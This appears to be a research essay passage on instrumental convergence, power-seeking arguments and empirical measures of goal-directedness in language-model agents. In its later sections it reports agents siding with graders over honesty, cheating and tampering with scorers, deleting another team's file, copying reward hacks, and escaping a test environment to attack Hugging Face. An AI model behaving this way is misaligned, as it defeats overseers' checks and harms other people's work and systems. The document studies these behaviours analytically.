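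One test of whether an agent values a means for its own sake is what it would do if an honest and a dishonest act had exactly the same consequences, including for its later self. The arguments about limited reasoning and embedded agency give it no reason to prefer honesty in that case, but a commitment can. An agent that has made keeping promises a final goal, so that others will trust it, would keep a promise even when breaking it would serve its other goals better. An instrumental reasoner can therefore come to value a means for its own sake, but only by making it a final goal.

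### Means that serve many ends

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Survival lets an agent keep working towards its goal, and resources such as energy and materials are useful for making almost anything.

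These agents don't need a separate desire for survival or resources. The online entry *instrumental convergence* compares assuming such a desire to concluding that everyone on a plane must enjoy buying tickets because they all have one. The thesis also doesn't imply that an agent must protect one particular body. Bostrom points out that a program able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any single copy.

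In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seem to support the thesis. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room that leads to three other outcomes, and all four outcomes are permanent. If we know nothing about its goals, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will enter the room with probability 3/4. The theorems generalise this result. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the outcomes, at least as many favour the choice that leads to more outcomes as favour the one that leads to fewer.

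This example assumes that the agent cares about the distant future. If it cares only about the next moment, it compares shutting down with standing just inside the room, and is equally likely to choose either.

### Doubts about convergence

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Having more options isn't always an advantage either, because it takes time to consider them.

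To find out what a rational agent would pursue, Gallow imagines one, Sia, with random desires about every possible way the world could turn out. If Sia has only two options in a one-off decision, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would give it more resources. But Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or allow more choices later.

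The last of these isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If there are at most ten rounds, Sia has eleven plans, since it can take the safe option in any one of the ten rounds or never take it. Ten of these plans begin with roulette, so if Sia is equally likely to choose any plan, it will probably play.

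Gallow's result is a good reason not to conclude from random desires alone that an agent will try to survive. But Gallow assumes that how much Sia likes one possible world is unrelated to how much it likes any other. Most goals aren't like that. An agent that wants paperclips will value a world with 1,001 of them slightly more than an otherwise identical world with 1,000. Resources are useful to such an agent because its desires follow a pattern, which Gallow's random desires lack.

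*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the thesis. It defines one position as giving an agent more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and some extra ones. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. Surviving usually gives an agent more power than being destroyed, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed.

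However, most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, and the paper proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict how agents will choose in every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the other three. The table shows the best expected utility two agents could get.

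| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please, with only one bad outcome, wants the power to prevent that outcome, while an agent that is hard to please, with only one good outcome, wants the power to promote it. We can't tell which power is more attractive without knowing something about the agent's goals.

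*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that even if power is useful and agents pursue it, they may not pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

The paper also argues against predicting an agent's behavior by counting its options. Suppose designers replace shutdown in the earlier example with a place called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and where it can count ten kinds of sheep. Ten of the thirteen possible outcomes are now in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning the agent will probably go there. If that reasoning is right, designers could easily make such agents harmless. But a sophisticated agent might see little difference between counting sheep and shutting down, in which case the number of options is a poor guide to what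 agents will do.

This is a strong objection to relying on Turner's theorems, which don't address how agents acquire their goals. The paper gives the analogy of a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street. If there are more ways to harm her, more ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime, but a decent person doesn't become more likely to commit one. The paper predicts that a superintelligent agent would learn that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. Even if it does learn this, it may not care, so the objection removes one argument for expecting agents to seek power but doesn't show that they won't.

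### How horizon and goals affect the conclusion

Suppose a robot can either deliver ten parcels a day or spend five days building a second robot, after which the two would deliver twenty a day. Building is better only if the job lasts more than ten days. If the job never ends, building is better unless the robot values each day's deliveries at least 13% less than the previous day's. Gallow's example of an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible is an extreme case, because gathering resources would just delay the milk.

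An agent with a modest goal can still use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Suppose success is worth 100 and there is a 1% chance of a mistake, which each check cuts to a tenth of its previous level. The first check is worth 0.9, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If each check uses resources worth 0.05, the agent should stop after two. If checking uses nothing the agent values and it has nothing better to do, it should never stop. A satisficer that accepted a 99% chance of success wouldn't check at all.

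Competition makes resources harder to acquire. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to gather resources without limit for a very wide range of goals, because advanced technology would make them easy to acquire. He is less sure about an agent with equally powerful rivals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* likewise finds the thesis most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever an agent wants. Where even the strongest agents can't hope for that much power, seeking it is risky and may mean giving up things they value more.

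A person can also gain power without taking it from others. In an example from the same paper, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings just by suggesting them. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting a mushroom pizza only if the others can't prevent it.

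## Means-end reasoning in language-model agents

People who predict that capable agents will seek power assume that those agents will pursue some end steadily. General ability may produce this steadiness by making a system better at keeping its actions in line with a goal. But a system could also get much better at solving problems without becoming any more single-minded. Researchers can investigate this with language-model agents by giving the same tasks to many models of differing ability.

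### Trying a step and revising it

A language model only produces text, so to make it act, developers connect it to software that carries out its instructions. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave such agents simulated blocks to measure and stack. The agent can write free-form reasoning before it names one action. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the whole text before it writes again. If a block has ended up on the wrong tower, the agent can move it before going on.

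The reasoning an agent writes between actions can work as a search, in which it compares candidate plans by their predicted results. Suppose five blocks are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 cm tall, and the agent has to build two towers with the lower one as tall as possible. It might start by adding each block to whichever tower is shorter, which gives towers of 20 and 15 cm. It writes this down, tries putting the 9 and the 8 together instead, and gets 17 and 18. The heights add up to 35, so the lower tower can't be taller than 17 and the agent can stop. Writing also lets the agent do more computation for a hard choice, because the network does only a limited amount for each word.

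Models don't always use this opportunity. Everitt and colleagues had to nudge every model they tested before it reliably understood that its first arrangement might not be the best. They also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. A model's written search also may not determine its action. Someone could test this by changing a height in the model's notes and checking whether it picks a different arrangement.

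### How fully models use their abilities

An agent can fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't make full use of the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues count only the second as a lack of goal-directedness. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

If random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm on average, the agent averages 17 cm and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, the agent scores 2/3 because it achieves 2 cm of a possible 3 cm improvement over random stacking. A clumsy agent that does its best scores 1, but clumsiness lowers the score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which depends on how well a goal predicts behaviour. The stone that can't move towards the cheese has no score, because its actual and possible improvements are both 0. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness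 objectively, but they accept that allowing for abilities could in theory deal with cases like this.

Everitt and colleagues used four tasks, and tested the abilities that each one requires separately.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
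| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same, plus building |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

To estimate what an agent could achieve on the first task, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts, each time adding similar errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks.

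No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the first or last task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The main reason was that the models measured too little. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, but the average of four readings is off by about 0.5 cm, and the average of sixteen by 0.25 cm. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

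These results favour the view that a model's ability does not fully determine how well it pursues a goal. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers as instructed, but on the plan-and-execute task it did no better than models that were worse at building. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting trait of each model.

However, the score only concerns the goal in the instructions. Developers may also have trained the models to be brief or to finish quickly, and an agent with that second goal could be right to stop measuring early. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but left them well below what it could have achieved. The tests also date from March and April 2025, so they are weak evidence of how fully current agents use their abilities.

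### Mistaken beliefs or a lack of purpose

An agent that moves away from its goal may not be pursuing it, or may be wrong about where it is. Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases by examining the internals of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text. It made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

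The model was also good at instrumental goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, something like habit led it to pursue a means that no longer served its goal.

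To find out how a language model represented a grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The classifier was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid the classifier decoded. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

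This is a promising way to separate beliefs from goals, but 57.9% probably overstates the share of mistakes that an inaccurate map explains. There are only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Also, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. If the model were acting on the decoded map, one would expect the opposite. The researchers reply that the decoded map assigns a single position to an agent or goal whose position the model represents only vaguely.

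Before the model wrote any reasoning, a second classifier, built to detect plans, could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time and its next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, the classifier could predict the next move 66.5% of the time but became worse at predicting longer plans. The model may therefore start with a rough route and use its reasoning to settle on the next step. But changing the model's internal activity affected its choices only when Arghal and colleagues changed every layer at once. In the Sokoban networks, by contrast, researchers could change a specific plan and the agent would follow the new one. There is much weaker evidence that gpt-oss-20b uses the map and plans that researchers can read from it.

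### Consistent preferences

Pursuing goals steadily also requires preferences that don't contradict one another. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a single utility function fits the choices language models make across many scenarios. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences. It also examines whether the models value gambles by their expected utility.

Consistency of this kind is unlikely to arise by chance. If a model compared three outcomes in pairs and chose at random each time, its preferences would form a cycle a quarter of the time, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Ten outcomes contain 120 sets of three, so random choices would produce 30 cycles on average. A model that produced none would almost certainly have some stable way of choosing.

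A model can choose consistently between outcomes without having any ends. For example, it could always choose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet. Larger models may also be better at reproducing a ranking that is common in their training text. Rewording the outcomes would expose the alphabetical rule. Another check is whether the model will work for what it says it prefers. Aristotle noted that people can wish for things they do nothing to bring about, and a model's stated preferences may be wishes in this sense. If an agent put no more effort into tasks that led to the outcome it said it preferred, its consistent answers would reveal little about its goals.

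### Systematic and random error

Even an agent with consistent preferences may act on them erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. The table applies these terms to three travellers who plan to reach the airport at the same time.

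| Arrival compared with the plan | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 minutes late | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 minutes early or 30 late, equally often | 0 | 900 | 1 |
| 10 minutes early or 50 late, equally often | 400 | 900 | 0.69 |

The first traveller might be aiming for a later time. The second seems to be aiming for the right time and missing.

Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family the same questions and coding tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. On questions that led to longer reasoning, a larger share of the error came from variance. This could be because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate but considerably less consistent with each other.

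Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions, but the same or higher error-incoherence on the hardest, although the increase was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

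Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Larger models aren't necessarily more erratic, because error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error. If a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though it has become steadier and more accurate. On the hardest questions, the larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their remaining errors was inconsistent. For predicting whether an agent can carry out a long plan, the amount of variance matters more than its share of the error.

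Small random errors can ruin a long plan. If each step carries a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the plan unless repaired, an agent that repairs none has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its chance rises to 90%. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent acting in the world often can't start again and average its attempts. Whether more capable agents pursue long-term goals more steadily may therefore depend largely on how well they notice and repair mistakes.

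They also argue that we shouldn't expect AI to act like an optimiser by default. A language model generates text step by step, and very few possible processes of this kind steadily optimise anything. But developers train agents to get results rather than picking a process at random, and this training favours processes that reach a goal.

A wrong answer in these experiments may have nothing to do with a goal. Someone who always gets the same chemistry question wrong isn't trying to get it wrong. Conversely, an agent with a stable unintended goal might pursue it by different means each time and so look erratic. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks were close to what people wanted. They worry that where an objective is badly specified, bias towards it will come to dominate as models improve.

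### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what a model does, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. The model might learn to pursue what its developers want or high scores from the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both goals lead to the same behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability, without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking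 it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Average share siding with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 58% |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 89% |

A model that ignored both sets of documents would break the promise equally often in both cases, so the last column would be 50%. The earlier version was fairly close to 50%, while the later one nearly always did what it believed the grader wanted, whether or not that was honest.

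To check whether the later version had simply become more responsive to anybody's preferences, the researchers taught models about coding style preferences, such as using double quotation marks, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader.

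This is good evidence of means-end reasoning, for the same reason as the experiments in which rats learned to dislike a food. The researchers changed what the model believed about an outcome, and its action changed to match. Telling the model what the grader wanted would have been less convincing, because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test. One model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

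The result also shows that a model can become steadier without pursuing the intended end. The later version's choices were more predictable from a single end, but its developers had not chosen that end. On a measure like Everitt and colleagues', which assesses only pursuit of the assigned goal, such a model could seem to be losing its goal-directedness while it was pursuing a different goal.

Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to avoid being modified. One could try to find out by convincing the model that approval no longer affected its training. If approval was only a means, the model should then stop seeking it. It is also unclear whether greater ability caused the change, because the later version had also spent longer in an environment that rewarded pleasing a grader.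 Training for a particular kind of success can strengthen the tendency. The researchers found an average shift towards the grader's preference of 86 percentage points in a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the ordinary version.

### Agents that cheat

Cheating is a more direct sign that an agent isn't pursuing what the user wants. The AI safety company Gray Swan tested 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios to see how often they cheated on ordinary tasks. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little.

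These rates don't support the idea that greater ability leads to more cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra, which did so well in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, cheated least. But companies train their models differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ability.

An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, achieves the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up shared storage and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Deleting the file was an effective means to the assigned end, but the agent erred by giving no weight to anything else. An agent that tampers with a scorer, by contrast, may not be pursuing the assigned end at all.

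A low rate of cheating is equally ambiguous, because the agent may care about what the user wants or may expect the grader to punish cheating. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish the two. If a model that rarely cheats starts cheating once it believes the grader doesn't mind, its earlier good behaviour was probably a means to approval.

Rates of cheating are also hard to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and so builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks. In a separate analysis, NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of cheating it reported, but acknowledges that it may have missed others. NIST adds that the problem may grow if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

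Agents can take extreme measures to get a good score. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. This is strong evidence that current agents can pursue an end over many steps and find means that nobody suggested to them, though a single incident doesn't show how often they do so.

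Other agents' behaviour can matter as much as an agent's own training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem on which agents could see no teammates' work. The cheating rate was 70% among those that had previously seen a cheat succeed and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty.

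An agent that wanted only to have its work accepted would have good reason to copy a cheat that had succeeded, and much less reason to copy one that had failed. Yet most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Some may have thought the rejection was a mistake, because they had heard that passing the tests was enough. Where that isn't the explanation, copying a rejected cheat looks more like imitation than means-end reasoning. But nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", so the outcome made some difference. Imitation and forecasting probably both affect what these agents do, as habit and forecasting both affect what rats do.

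### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two views make different predictions about what will happen as models become more capable.

| Measurement | If ability brings steady pursuit of goals | If the two come apart |
|---|---|---|
| How fully an agent uses its abilities | It approaches full use, even on long and tedious tasks | It varies between models of similar ability, and strong models still leave abilities unused |
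| Random error on long tasks | It falls quickly, because agents repair their mistakes | It continues to ruin long plans after systematic error has almost gone |
| Stated preferences | They predict what the agent will work for | They become more consistent but predict little |
| Choices after a change in beliefs | One end explains them in many settings | The end that explains them differs from setting to setting |

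At present, the unused abilities that Everitt and colleagues found and the agents that copied rejected cheats fit the second view better. The growing consistency of stated preferences and the later version of o3 fit the first, although o3 came to pursue an unintended end. None of these studies varied general ability while holding everything else fixed. Researchers could do so by training models of several sizes on the same tasks with the same graders, and taking all four measurements on each. Where a model seemed to neglect its assigned goal, they would also need to test whether another end, such as finishing quickly or pleasing the grader, explained its choices better. If no candidate end explained the choices of a model with great general ability, that would be the best evidence that general intelligence can exist without instrumental rationality.
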